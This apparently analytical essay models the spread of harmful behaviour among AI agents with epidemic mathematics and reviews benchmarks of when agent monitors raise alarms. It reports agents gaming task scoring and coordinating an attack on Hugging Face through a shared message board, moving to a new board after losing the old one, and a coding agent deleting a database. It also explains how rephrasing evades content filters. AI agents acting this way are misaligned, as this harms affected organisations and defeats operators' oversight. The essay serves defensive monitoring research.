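*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed three weeks of posts by 90,704 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 10,323 cascades of repeated text, whose sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Under this law, most cascades are small, but a few are so large that the average size in any one sample is unreliable. Each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, whereas the independent cascade model gives every contact the same chance of causing adoption, however many came before. This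 may be because the agents most open to a phrase adopt it early, so repeated exposures occur mostly among resistant agents.

A more basic problem is that a cascade in this study is a set of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase, sometimes only two words long. Agents that run on the same model and react to the same news will often write the same words without having read each other's posts, and the method counts this as spread.

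### An estimate from the message board

The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July is the best real case available, because Wijk and colleagues counted the agents on it. The first message went up at about 23:00 on 8 July. Three hours later 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. The formula for the doubling time gives:

| Period | Agents on the board | Doubling time |
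|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| Rest of the period, to the end of 13 July | 76 to about 1,200 | about 29 hours |

Assuming after three hours that growth on the board would continue at the same rate would have predicted about 2,800 agents three hours later, but there were 76. Waiting to use all six hours of data would have given a doubling time of 58 minutes, but growth was faster than that in the first three hours and slower in the last three.

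The figure of 31 minutes also depends heavily on the starting count of 1. Agents had been using a different board for about five hours before this one appeared. If ten of them moved over at the start, the count went from 10 to 53 and the doubling time was 75 minutes. The result also depends on what is counted. The agents had posted 1,188 messages after three hours, which gives a doubling time of about 18 minutes for messages. The number of messages grows faster than the number of agents when each agent also becomes more active, so anyone giving an estimate should always state what was counted.

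### What spoils such estimates

Part of the later growth came from new launches rather than spread. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the board. If an operator doubles the number of running agents, the number on the board can double too, even if each agent is no more likely to join. Tracking the share of running agents that are on the board at each moment corrects for this, but OpenAI has not published those figures, so outsiders can't make the correction.

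Agents may also behave alike because they face the same problem. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks had the same reason to look for a way to cheat, and they were all searching the same package server. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the earlier one, so agents came up with the idea of a board at least twice within hours. Independent inventions like these would make the count rise even if no agent read another's messages.

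In a few cases, the transcripts show whether an agent invented a practice or copied it. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, a directory where others could leave it messages. Nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and wrote in its reasoning that it might introduce a new convention. About eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had inspected it, noted the convention and made its own. Only the fourth mailbox was clearly copied, but a count of mailboxes would have treated all four alike.

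For the board as a whole, copying probably explains most of the early growth. Agents that came across the first message quickly posted their own, and they consistently opened them with the same two letters, which the messages quoted from the earlier board lack. But the board mainly gave them a means, and they arrived with the motive. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in how their task would be scored, 25 had an assignment or a share of the work from others, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (The tags overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check them in detail.)

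The number of agents that could find the board was also limited, because they had to be running at the time and have some reason to explore the server. The fast growth of the first three hours may largely reflect agents that were already searching nearby and found it within minutes of each other. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face reached its limit even sooner. It rose from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90%, and a share that starts at 20% reaches 80% after two doublings and cannot double again.

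The early counts also miss cases, because they include agents that posted but not those that only read. If a monitor detects the same fraction of cases throughout, the estimated doubling time is still correct, because the fraction cancels. A changing fraction distorts the estimate. For example, if it rises from a quarter to half, the count includes a doubling that never happened. Such a rise is likely just after an alarm, when people start looking harder.

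### Is it really an epidemic?

The best argument for the analogy is that agents that rarely start a harm will often join one. In RogueHandoff-20, agents that almost never caused harm in normal work often did so when they inherited a plan. The Hugging Face attack followed the same pattern. One agent found a way to extract data from the company's server, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds then switched to the attack. Safety tests of one agent at a time would have missed most of this risk. An operator using the analogy would record how many others an affected agent reaches, how many of those join in, and how long it stays active.

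The comparison with disease has limits because agents can organize. Agents on the board recruited volunteers, divided up work and improved how they communicated, and one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. What spread also kept changing. Participation jumped on 11 July after a technical discovery, and no R calculated from the day before could have predicted the jump. Spread can also fall suddenly. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning made agents nearly immune, and unlike a human vaccine, such a warning works as soon as someone adds it.

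Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks that pass from person to person from those in which everyone falls ill from one source, such as a contaminated well. In a single-source outbreak, the number of new cases depends on how many people use the source, and R has no clear meaning. The board was closer to a single-source outbreak, but it was a mixture of the two, since each new agent picked up the harm from the board and also added to it.

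Another weak point is the assumption that agents respond independently, which the five-agent example relied on when it multiplied the probabilities of separate links. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. If a message persuades one copy, it will probably persuade most of the others that see it, and if it fails on one, it may fail on all of them. Attacks will then die out early, or take over nearly every agent, more often than the formulas predict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared causes can shift the threshold, and they present R as something to estimate in each deployment.

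The epidemic models are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting more than a doubling or two ahead. A doubling time is worth reporting even when the cause of the growth is unclear, if the report also gives the period, the unit and the number of agents running, but R is worth reporting only if someone has traced what each agent read and did next. For a repeat of the July message board, a reasonable planning figure is a doubling time of 30 to 75 minutes in the first three hours. The slower growth after that is a poor basis for planning because it depended on when OpenAI launched new agents and how many agents had yet to join.

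## Turning the speed of spread into a limit on delay

An operator can turn a doubling time into a deadline, but the deadline depends on what "under control" means. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, gives several definitions that epidemiologists use. One calls an outbreak controllable if public health measures can quickly bring R below 1. Another requires the outbreak to end before the number of cases passes a set threshold. Each definition leads to its own limit on delay, and an operator can meet one limit while missing the other.

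### Staying within a harm budget

A harm budget, B, is the largest number of cases that the operator is prepared to accept before containment. For a harm that starts with N cases, setting N × 2^(t / doubling time) equal to B and solving for t gives the budget limit:

total delay < doubling time × log₂(B / N)

The logarithm is the number of times the harm can double before it reaches the budget. Starting from one case, with a budget of 10 cases and a doubling time of 40 minutes, the harm can double 3.32 times, which takes 133 minutes.

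Those 133 minutes have to cover detection, decision and execution. If responders take 30 minutes to decide (the time OpenAI now gives them to show that a severe alert is false) and the shutdown takes 20, the monitor has 83 minutes to raise the alarm. If it reads the logs only once an hour, 60 of those minutes could pass before its next check.

Doubling the budget from 10 cases to 20 adds only one doubling time, or 40 minutes. Errors in the doubling time are more serious. If the operator plans for harm that doubles every 40 minutes but it doubles every 20, there will be 100 cases after 133 minutes instead of 10.

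The same formula gives the time left after an alarm, with N as the current number of cases. If the monitor detects four cases and has missed none, 53 minutes remain. If it detects only half the cases, there are actually eight, and 13 minutes remain.

The formula describes average growth, but actual growth varies by chance. Suppose each case causes new ones at random moments, at a constant average rate. An operator who contains the harm after 133 minutes will find more than ten cases about 35% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the operator must contain the harm within 78 minutes.

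For the message board of July 2026, the limit depends on how many agents started it. Assuming one founder gives a doubling time of about 31 minutes, and assuming ten gives 75. With a budget of 20 agents, the limit is about 135 minutes for one founder but only 75 for ten, despite the slower growth, because the ten founders already use half the budget. With a budget of 50, the two assumptions give almost the same limit, just under three hours, because both match the count of 53 agents at about that time.

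### Making the spread die out

The other limit applies to each case separately. Suppose an active case causes β new cases an hour. For agents, β is the number of handoffs an hour multiplied by the share of recipients that adopt the harmful plan, so 2.5 handoffs an hour and one adoption in five give a β of 0.5. The monitor catches a share c of the cases, which is its coverage, and the operator stops each of these τ hours after it becomes active. The missed cases stay active for D hours, until the task ends or the agent recovers by itself. (D is a length of activity here, not a doubling time.)

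A caught case causes βτ others and a missed case causes βD. Weighting the two by how common they are gives:

R = cβτ + (1 − c)βD

The average number of new cases each case causes is β multiplied by the average time a case stays active. The spread dies out if cases stay active for less than 1/β hours on average, which is the average time an active case takes to cause another.

If β is 0.5 per hour and D is 8 hours, a missed case causes 4 others. At 90% coverage, missed cases contribute 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to R, so caught cases must contribute less than 0.6 to keep R below 1. Caught cases contribute 0.9 × 0.5 × τ = 0.45τ, so τ must be below 1.33 hours, or 80 minutes. At 75% coverage, missed cases alone contribute 0.25 × 4 = 1, so no response is fast enough to bring R below 1.

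| Coverage | R if caught cases stop instantly | Longest tolerable delay per case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 120 minutes |
| 95% | 0.2 | 101 minutes |
| 90% | 0.4 | 80 minutes |
| 85% | 0.6 | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 0.8 | 30 minutes |
| 75% | 1.0 | none |

Coverage must therefore exceed 1 − 1/(βD), however fast the response is. The operator can lower that minimum by shortening D. If every session ended automatically after four hours, a missed case would cause only 2 others. The minimum coverage would fall from 75% to 50%, and the limit on delay at 90% coverage would rise to 107 minutes. Limiting session length works even on cases the monitor misses, provided that the harm doesn't remain in a file or on a message board where the next session can find it.

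An R below 1 doesn't guarantee a small outbreak. At 90% coverage and a delay of 72 minutes, R is 0.94 and the average outbreak is 1/(1 − 0.94), or about 17 cases. To bring the average down to 10, the operator has to stop each caught case within 67 minutes.

An operator may know the doubling time without knowing β or R. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, show that growth rates give an equivalent threshold. If an intervention removes active cases at a constant rate, the spread stops once that rate exceeds the growth rate of the harm. This means the intervention must remove cases within 1.44 doubling times on average. In the example above, the harm doubles every 85 minutes when nobody intervenes, so the limit is 122 minutes, close to the 120 in the table. An operator can calculate this limit from only a count of cases over time, but it assumes that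 the intervention can reach every case.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that plenty of agents are still unaffected, so they tend to give stricter limits on delay than necessary. The die-out formula also assumes that a case spreads the harm at a constant rate while it is active. If agents pass on a plan mostly in their first few minutes, stopping them after an hour achieves much less than the formula predicts.

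The riskiest assumption is that the monitor has the same chance of catching every case. Agents pass on text, so a monitor that fails to recognise a harmful message once will probably miss the copies too. A monitor with 90% coverage might then catch every case in nine outbreaks and none in the tenth, where R would stay at 4. Operators should therefore measure coverage for different kinds of attack as well as across all cases.

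The inputs are uncertain too. *Model parameters and outbreak control for SARS* (2004) calculated R for the SARS virus under perfect isolation, using the whole range of plausible inputs. The median was 0.49, but a quarter of the values were above 1. The inputs for agents are even less certain.

### Two ways to stop a worm

The closest precedent in computing is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In the 2003 study *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms of this type to find out how fast a defence would have to react. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours.

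They compared two methods of blocking. Address blacklisting blocks traffic from machines already known to be infected, so each newly infected machine must be detected separately. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's signature, so detecting the worm once is enough to protect everyone. Blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours.

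The two formulas fit these numbers well. An infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, so it took 20 minutes on average to find one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. This time is 1/β, the die-out limit at full coverage. Content filtering stops the whole outbreak at once, so the budget limit applies. The number of infected machines doubled every 14 minutes, so growing from one to 3,600 (the 1% budget) would take about 160 minutes on average. The simulated limit of two hours is shorter, at least partly because Moore and colleagues designed for the worst 5% of outbreaks. After four hours without any defence, an average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, while one at the edge of the worst 5% had infected 80%.

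Defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with filtering, to keep infections to 10% for a worm ten times faster than Code-Red. For a worm a hundred times faster than Code-Red, they had to react within about 2 minutes even with filtering.

All these results assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic case, the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of the paths between individual machines. The faster worm, at ten times Code-Red's speed, still reached 18% of vulnerable machines, even when the defence reacted in under a second. At that speed, an infected machine finds roughly 680 vulnerable ones a day. The 1.1% of paths left unblocked would let it reach more than seven of them a day, enough to keep R well above 1.

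Which networks took part mattered more than how many did. Filtering at the 100 large providers, which carry other networks' traffic, worked much better than filtering at the edge of half of all customer networks, even though that half included more than 5,000 networks.

Shutting down rogue agents one at a time is like blacklisting, so an operator who does this must act much faster than one who can block the harmful message everywhere. But content filtering works only while the worm keeps the same signature. Agents can rephrase a message or move to another channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a new message board within three days of losing the old one. An operator can safely use the longer limit on delay only if the block also stops these variants.

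### Spread before the alarm

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, derived the same die-out condition for diseases:

R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ) < 1

R₀ is the number of people a case infects when nobody intervenes, ε is the share of cases that health services isolate, and θ is the share of transmission that happens before isolation. Replacing R₀ with βD, ε with c and θ with τ/D gives the formula above. The version with θ is more general because it also holds when the rate of spread varies. If isolation is perfect, θ must be below 1/R₀ so that a case infects fewer than one other person before isolation.

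They estimated both numbers for four viruses, assuming that isolation starts as soon as symptoms appear:

| Virus | R₀ | θ | Predicted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | isolation plus contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% | very difficult, even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | neither would have done much early on |

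HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is harder to control, because most transmission happens before the infected person has symptoms. Each day of delay between symptoms and isolation raises θ and makes control harder.

Agents could have a high θ too. Suppose an agent puts a poisoned document in a shared folder and only later does something visibly harmful. If a monitor watches only for harmful actions, most of the spread happens before its first possible alarm, so responding faster to that alarm will barely reduce R. Watching for an earlier sign, such as the document itself, would help more. Fraser and colleagues make a similar point about smallpox, where θ depends on whether doctors isolate patients at the first fever or wait for the rash.

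Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, also turned such a condition into deadlines for a real reporting system, covering six diseases in the Netherlands. They measured timeliness by the share of infections that had already happened when a case was reported, which let them compare slow diseases with fast ones. Stopping only the reported patient from infecting others was almost no use, because for most of the diseases over 90% of the infections that patient would cause had already happened. Tracing the people the patient had infected worked much better. With tracing, the median reporting delay for measles had to be at most 5 days, or 2 by a stricter test, but it was actually 9. For hepatitis A, the limit was 17 days, or 8 by the stricter test, and the actual median was 8.6.

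An agency with a shorter delay than another could therefore still be the one that acts too late. A median delay of 9 days was far too long for measles, but nearly the same delay was acceptable for hepatitis A. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* later used these limits, along with legal deadlines, to judge the Dutch system.

Bonačić Marinović and colleagues also found a limit on the share of cases that can go unreported. Even if doctors reported every known case on the day symptoms began, control would fail once more than 29% of hepatitis A cases went unreported. The limit was 12% for measles and only 1.5% for hepatitis B. None of the six diseases could be controlled with more than about 30% of cases unreported.

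### Which delay matters most

A chain of delays can matter in more detail than its total suggests. Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, modelled the time from symptoms to a positive test separately from the time needed to trace contacts. They assumed that about 40% of transmission came before symptoms and that physical distancing had already reduced R to 1.2. If health services isolated each diagnosed person and traced 80% of infected contacts, they prevented this share of onward transmission:

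| Time from symptoms to test result | Contacts traced at once | Contacts traced after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 79.9% | 62.4% |
| 3 days | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| 7 days | 4.9% | 0.7% |

A three-day delay before the test result was much more harmful than a three-day delay afterwards, because a late result lets both the patient and the contacts go on infecting others. With a testing delay of three days or more, even perfect tracing could not bring R below 1. For agents, the testing delay would correspond to the time before anyone stops the first agent, and the tracing delay to the time needed to find the agents it has reached.

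Most of the benefit in one scenario of tracing by mobile app probably came from faster testing. With a fifth of people using the app, the scenario reduced R by 17.6%, while conventional tracing reduced it by only 2.5% despite reaching far more contacts. That seems to favour speed over coverage, but the app scenario assumed instant testing and the conventional one a four-day wait. The app could trace only 4% of contacts, since both people need to have it.

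Catching more cases changes little if the response is so slow that a caught case stays active almost as long as a missed one. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, describes a model in which tracing more contacts brought very little benefit once the average tracing time exceeded six days.

A faster response with lower coverage can still be better than a slower one with higher coverage when the aim is fewer cases over a fixed period, rather than an R below 1. *Optimal Timing Regularly Outperforms Higher Coverage in Preventative Measles Supplementary Immunization Campaigns* simulated a population in which only 30% of children received routine vaccination. A campaign that reached half the children a month late led to a smaller outbreak over the following year than one that reached 95% of them six months late. An operator who can't yet reach the minimum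 coverage should therefore still respond quickly, because a fast partial response can give them more time to reach it.

These results come from models, and the evidence from practice is much weaker. In *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, another systematic review, 18 modelling studies agreed that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the spread, but that slower tracing could only slow it. The 14 observational studies also linked tracing to better control, but the review rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

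In September and October 2020, an accident in England kept 15,861 positive COVID-19 results from reaching the tracing system on time, which allowed an unusually direct test of the effects of delay. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared these cases with others from the same days. Tracing took six days instead of three. The study found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although an earlier model had suggested up to a third more infections and 30 to 40% more deaths. However, among people whom the patients' contacts had met outside their households, the share infected rose from 5.9% to 7.9%.

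This doesn't show that delay is harmless. The patients got their own test results on time and could isolate, and the comparison group had slow tracing too. Tracing also reached only 51% of contacts in the delayed group and 58% in the comparison group. In the die-out formula, an extra hour of delay adds cβ to R, so delay raises R less when coverage is low. An operator with poor coverage could therefore conclude from its own records that speed hardly matters, when the main problem is that too few cases get any response.

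### When a late correction makes things worse

A repeated correction based on old information can do harm, unlike the late responses discussed so far, which were only less useful than early ones. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies such corrections in a model of agents that discuss a factual claim. Each agent's belief is a number. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier pushes them towards the truth. Because checking takes time, the verifier responds to the error from several rounds ago.

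In the simplest version the neighbours exert no pull, and one agent's error follows this rule, where k is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds:

next error = current error − k × (error δ rounds ago)

Suppose the error has been 1 for some time, the delay is two rounds and k is 0.7. The error falls to 0.3, but the verifier is still correcting for the old error of 1. The error overshoots to −1.31, then swings back to 1.56, and the swings keep growing. If k is 0.5, the error also overshoots, but the swings shrink towards zero, first reaching −0.75 and then 0.56.

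The corrections are stable only if k is below 2 × sin(π / (4δ + 2)), where δ is the delay in rounds. This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and 0.285 for five. It can be higher if neighbours help pull an agent towards the truth without delay. If messages between agents arrive as late as the corrections, the neighbours' pull counts towards the same limit, so the verifier's corrections must be weaker to remain stable.

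In one of three tests of the idea, Itkin simulated a verifier whose push levels off for large errors. Instability began within 2% of the predicted strength, which supports the mathematics but provides no evidence about language models.

The second test used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. At a k of 0.5, a delay of five rounds made the group's estimate overshoot the truth in both directions in 96 to 100% of runs for five of the models, and in 58% for the sixth. Without the delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. But an outside program that knew the right answers calculated each correction, and the agents were told to follow it. The test therefore shows that language models can pass on an unstable correction, but it doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking is unstable.

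The third test was closer to ordinary fact-checking, with 400 questions and a language model as the verifier. It compared immediate feedback with feedback five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, and the data were inconclusive about whether the delay made their errors more or less variable. Itkin also reports that the delays in some earlier experiments were mislabelled.

The ceiling therefore exists in the model, but it is a poor source of numbers for a deployment. It matters little for shutting down an agent, which happens once, but it could matter for a monitor that keeps adjusting agents' permissions or instructions. Such a monitor should make smaller corrections when its information is old, or wait to see the effect of one correction before making the next.

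### Harms that do not spread

For a harm that accumulates at a steady rate, the limit is simpler:

total delay < harm budget / rate of harm

If an agent leaks 1,000 records an hour and the operator can tolerate losing 500, the leak must be contained within 30 minutes. Doubling the tolerable loss doubles the time available, but for a harm that spreads, it adds only the time the harm takes to double.

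Faster containment can partly make up for lower coverage here, because there is no threshold to miss. Suppose a leak exposes 1,000 records an hour and lasts eight hours if missed. A monitor that catches 90% of leaks and contains each after an hour allows an average loss of 1,700 records per leak. One that catches only 80% but contains them instantly allows 1,600. Although its average is slightly lower, the faster monitor misses twice as many leaks, and each missed leak exposes 8,000 records. An operator who cannot survive a loss of that size should still prefer the monitor with better coverage.

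A single irreversible action leaves no time for a response. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the first case used up the whole budget. B then equals N, so the budget limit is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1), which is zero. Only a check that can block the action before it runs is useful. If an agent repeats such an action, for example by deleting one customer's files after another, a later alarm can still save the remaining files, and the limit for steady harm applies.

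Many incidents combine these patterns, and the operator must then act within the shortest limit. Suppose a harmful instruction starts with one agent, doubles its reach every 40 minutes and makes each affected agent leak 1,000 records an hour. A budget of ten affected agents allows 133 minutes. A budget of 5,000 leaked records runs out sooner, after 105 minutes, because the number of leaking agents keeps growing. It would last five hours if only one agent were leaking.

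## Scoring a monitor by when it raises the alarm

An operator who has worked out a limit on delay can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether a monitor can meet it. Epidemiologists have the same problem with programs that search health data for outbreaks, because an alarm is of little use after an outbreak has peaked. They score these programs on speed as well as accuracy, and in 2026 several research groups started doing the same for monitors of AI agents.

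### Time measures from disease surveillance

The simplest measure is days to detection, the number of days from the start of an outbreak to the first alarm during it. Texier, Alldoji and colleagues (2019), in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, also measured the share of an outbreak's cases that occur before detection. Their third measure is a timeliness score, the share of the outbreak's duration that is left when the alarm sounds:

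timeliness = 1 − (days to detection / length of the outbreak in days)

An alarm on the first day scores 1, and a missed outbreak scores 0.

Suppose an outbreak lasts 20 days and causes 100 cases, and the alarm comes after 5 days. The timeliness score is 0.75 no matter how many people fell ill in those 5 days. If the disease spreads from person to person, perhaps 10 people are ill by then, and a quick response could prevent many of the other 90 cases. If most of the patients ate the same bad food on the first day, 80 may already be ill. A score based on the share of cases instead of the share of time reflects this difference.

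Texier and colleagues tested six standard algorithms on simulated outbreaks modelled on a real norovirus outbreak. The most sensitive one caught 89% of outbreaks, after an average of 41% of the cases had occurred. Only 37% of the days it flagged were real outbreak days. A method that combined all six algorithms raised that figure to 90%, but it caught only 66% of outbreaks and detected them later, after 60% of the cases had occurred.

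Much of that lateness came from missed outbreaks, each of which counts as a loss of 100% of the outbreak's duration. On average, the combined method lost 56% and the sensitive algorithm lost 38%. Without the misses, the losses are about 33% and 30%, so the two were almost equally fast on the outbreaks they caught.

With real data, the difference between detecting an outbreak and detecting it on time can be very large. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, studied two systems that collect online reports about disease, using influenza outbreaks in 24 countries. Tracking the number of reports caught 175 of 238 outbreaks at some point, or 74%. It caught only 22 of them, or 9%, within two weeks of the start. (The start dates were estimates from laboratory counts, so errors in the dates may explain some of the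 near misses.)

### What to do with missed outbreaks

A missed outbreak has no days to detection, so the easy solution is to leave it out of the average. This can make a poor detector look good. Here are two invented detectors facing ten outbreaks of 20 days each:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Five large outbreaks | caught after 2 days | caught after 3 days |
| Four small outbreaks | caught after 8 days | missed |
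| One very small outbreak | missed | missed |
| Average delay, caught outbreaks only | 4.7 days | 3.0 days |
| Average delay, each miss counted as 20 days | 6.2 days | 11.5 days |

Detector B never catches an outbreak sooner than detector A, but its average delay is shorter because it misses the difficult outbreaks and the average leaves out misses. Counting each miss as the worst possible delay corrects this.

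Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, use this correction but acknowledge that the penalty is high. They suggest that half the outbreak's length may be fairer, because a detector that has missed the peak is unlikely to raise its first alarm afterwards. In the example, that would give averages of 5.2 and 6.5 days, and A would still score better. They warn that without a penalty, an algorithm that detects only big outbreaks with a sharp early rise could appear more timely than one that detects far more outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* instead gives every missed outbreak a fixed delay of 28 days.

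Another solution is to compare detectors only on the outbreaks that all of them caught, as Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) did in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. In the example, the delay would then be 2 days for A and 3 for B. This compares the detectors' speed fairly but doesn't measure how many outbreaks each one caught, so it needs to be reported with the detection rate.

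Some tests of AI monitors also leave misses out of their timing averages. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) averages the delay only over the unsafe conversations and answers that a monitor correctly flagged, and *AgentForesight* (2026) does the same with its average error in steps. Both report a separate figure that penalises misses, which readers need to rank two monitors.

### Delay against false alarms

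Lowering a detector's alarm threshold makes it faster but causes more false alarms. A detection delay is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve shows both. It has one point for each threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the time to detection on the vertical axis. If one detector's curve is lower everywhere, that detector is faster at any given false-alarm rate. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

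Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, used such curves for a system that looks for unknown diseases in emergency-department records. They count an alarm that comes before the outbreak begins as a false alarm but set its delay to zero, so a false alarm can give a detector the best possible delay. This matters little on a graph that also shows the false alarms, but the delay would be misleading on its own.

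Their system also shows how much the measured delay depends on the starting point. On 14 September 2014, it first calculated a probability above 50% that an unknown disease was present. This was six days after officials at a Utah hospital suspected an outbreak of enterovirus D68 and nine days before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention confirmed the virus in the state.

### StepShield

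Felicia and colleagues released StepShield, a test of when monitors of coding agents raise the alarm, in January 2026. They collected 127 incident patterns from their own work with deployed agents, from security databases and from reports of AI failures. Language models then wrote 9,429 agent runs based on these patterns. The runs are 3 to 20 steps long, and the harmful ones cover six categories, including data theft, destructive actions and hidden backdoors. Each harmful run has a label on its first harmful step.

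The main test used 216 runs based on incidents that had played no part in developing the monitors. Half were harmful, and the other half were harmless versions of the same tasks. Each monitor saw one proposed step at a time, before the step ran, and only its first flag counted. Felicia and colleagues scored the timing in two main ways:

- **Early intervention rate:** of the harmful runs that the monitor flags, the share that it flags at the first harmful step or within the next three steps.
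- **Intervention gap:** the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the flag. It is negative if the flags tend to come before the harm.

If the harm begins at step 8, a flag at any step from 8 to 11 counts as early intervention. A flag at step 5 gets no credit, because Felicia and colleagues treat it as a false alarm even though the run turns harmful later.

The study tested four monitors. One was a language-model judge running on GPT-4.1-mini, and another was a pattern matcher with 847 rules for suspicious code. A third enforced 23 categories of behavioural constraint, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder. The fourth was a hybrid that used the pattern matcher first and sent uncertain steps to the judge.

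| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Early catches among all harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 95% | 6% | 95% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps | 85% |
| Hybrid | 76% | 44% | 66% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps | 30% |
| Pattern matcher | 86% | 78% | 54% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps | 20% |
| Constraints | 24% | 25% | 50% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps | 2% |

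The pattern matcher caught 86% of harmful runs, but its timing was no better than chance. Flagging every run at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24. Over three quarters of the pattern matcher's flags in harmful runs came before anything harmful had happened.

The early intervention rate leaves out missed runs, so it has the same weakness as an average over caught outbreaks. Multiplying it by recall corrects this and gives the last column. The correction matters when comparing judges that run on different models. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest early intervention rate, 0.97, compared with 0.93 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini also missed more harmful runs than the other two, and each model caught 85 or 86% of all harmful runs early. The advantage of o4-mini was its false-positive rate of 0.9%, compared with 5.6% for the other two.

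The results also depend heavily on which runs the test uses. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge had an early intervention rate of only 0.59, a recall of 62% and a false-positive rate of 36%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the larger one shares templates with the material used to develop the monitors. They believe this made its harmless runs unusually hard for the judge. Language models wrote the runs in both sets, and nobody knows which set is closer to real agents at work.

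### Does accuracy hide timing?

Felicia and colleagues claim that accuracy and recall do not show the fourfold gap between the judge (0.89) and the pattern matcher (0.23). This is roughly true of recall, which was 95% for the judge and 86% for the pattern matcher. But the pattern matcher also flagged 78% of harmless runs, so its accuracy was only 54%, barely better than chance. Accuracy ranked the four monitors in the same order as the early intervention rate did, and it was enough to reject the pattern matcher without a timed score.

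Their proof that equally accurate monitors can differ in timing is still valid. Two monitors can both be 100% accurate even if one has an early intervention rate of 1 and the other has a rate of 0. But the proof doesn't show how common such pairs are among real monitors.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that monitors that score well when timing is ignored rarely score badly when it counts. The study took 4,033 runs from five existing benchmarks and labelled the last step at which a monitor could still prevent the harm. Each monitor received an ordinary score, which combines the share of unsafe runs it caught with the share of safe runs it left alone, and a timed score, which counted an unsafe run as caught only if the monitor stepped in by that step. Across monitors, the correlation between the two scores was 0.982.

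That correlation is high partly because both scores include the same share of safe runs. The timed score also gives full credit for stepping in far too early, so a monitor that is never late gets the same result on both. The correlation suggests that late flags rarely change a monitor's ranking, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of premature ones.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found a much bigger difference between accuracy and timing. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. Others contain prompt injections, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. A flag counts as timely only if it falls in the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits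 to anything harmful and ends with the action that completes the attacker's goal.

With false positives limited to 10%, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the decomposition attacks, but only 14 to 50% of first flags fell in the window. Two monitors based on the model Gemma 4 caught similar shares of attacks but differed in how many they flagged in time. Both read the whole conversation so far. The one that judged the intent of the requests caught 96% of attacks and flagged only 17% of all attacks in time, while the one that judged the agent's latest action caught 94% and flagged 43% in time.

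However, much of this difference arose because the monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early to fall within the window. After adjusting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that the two monitors performed about equally well. Accuracy did not show this difference in timing, which an operator might not care about.

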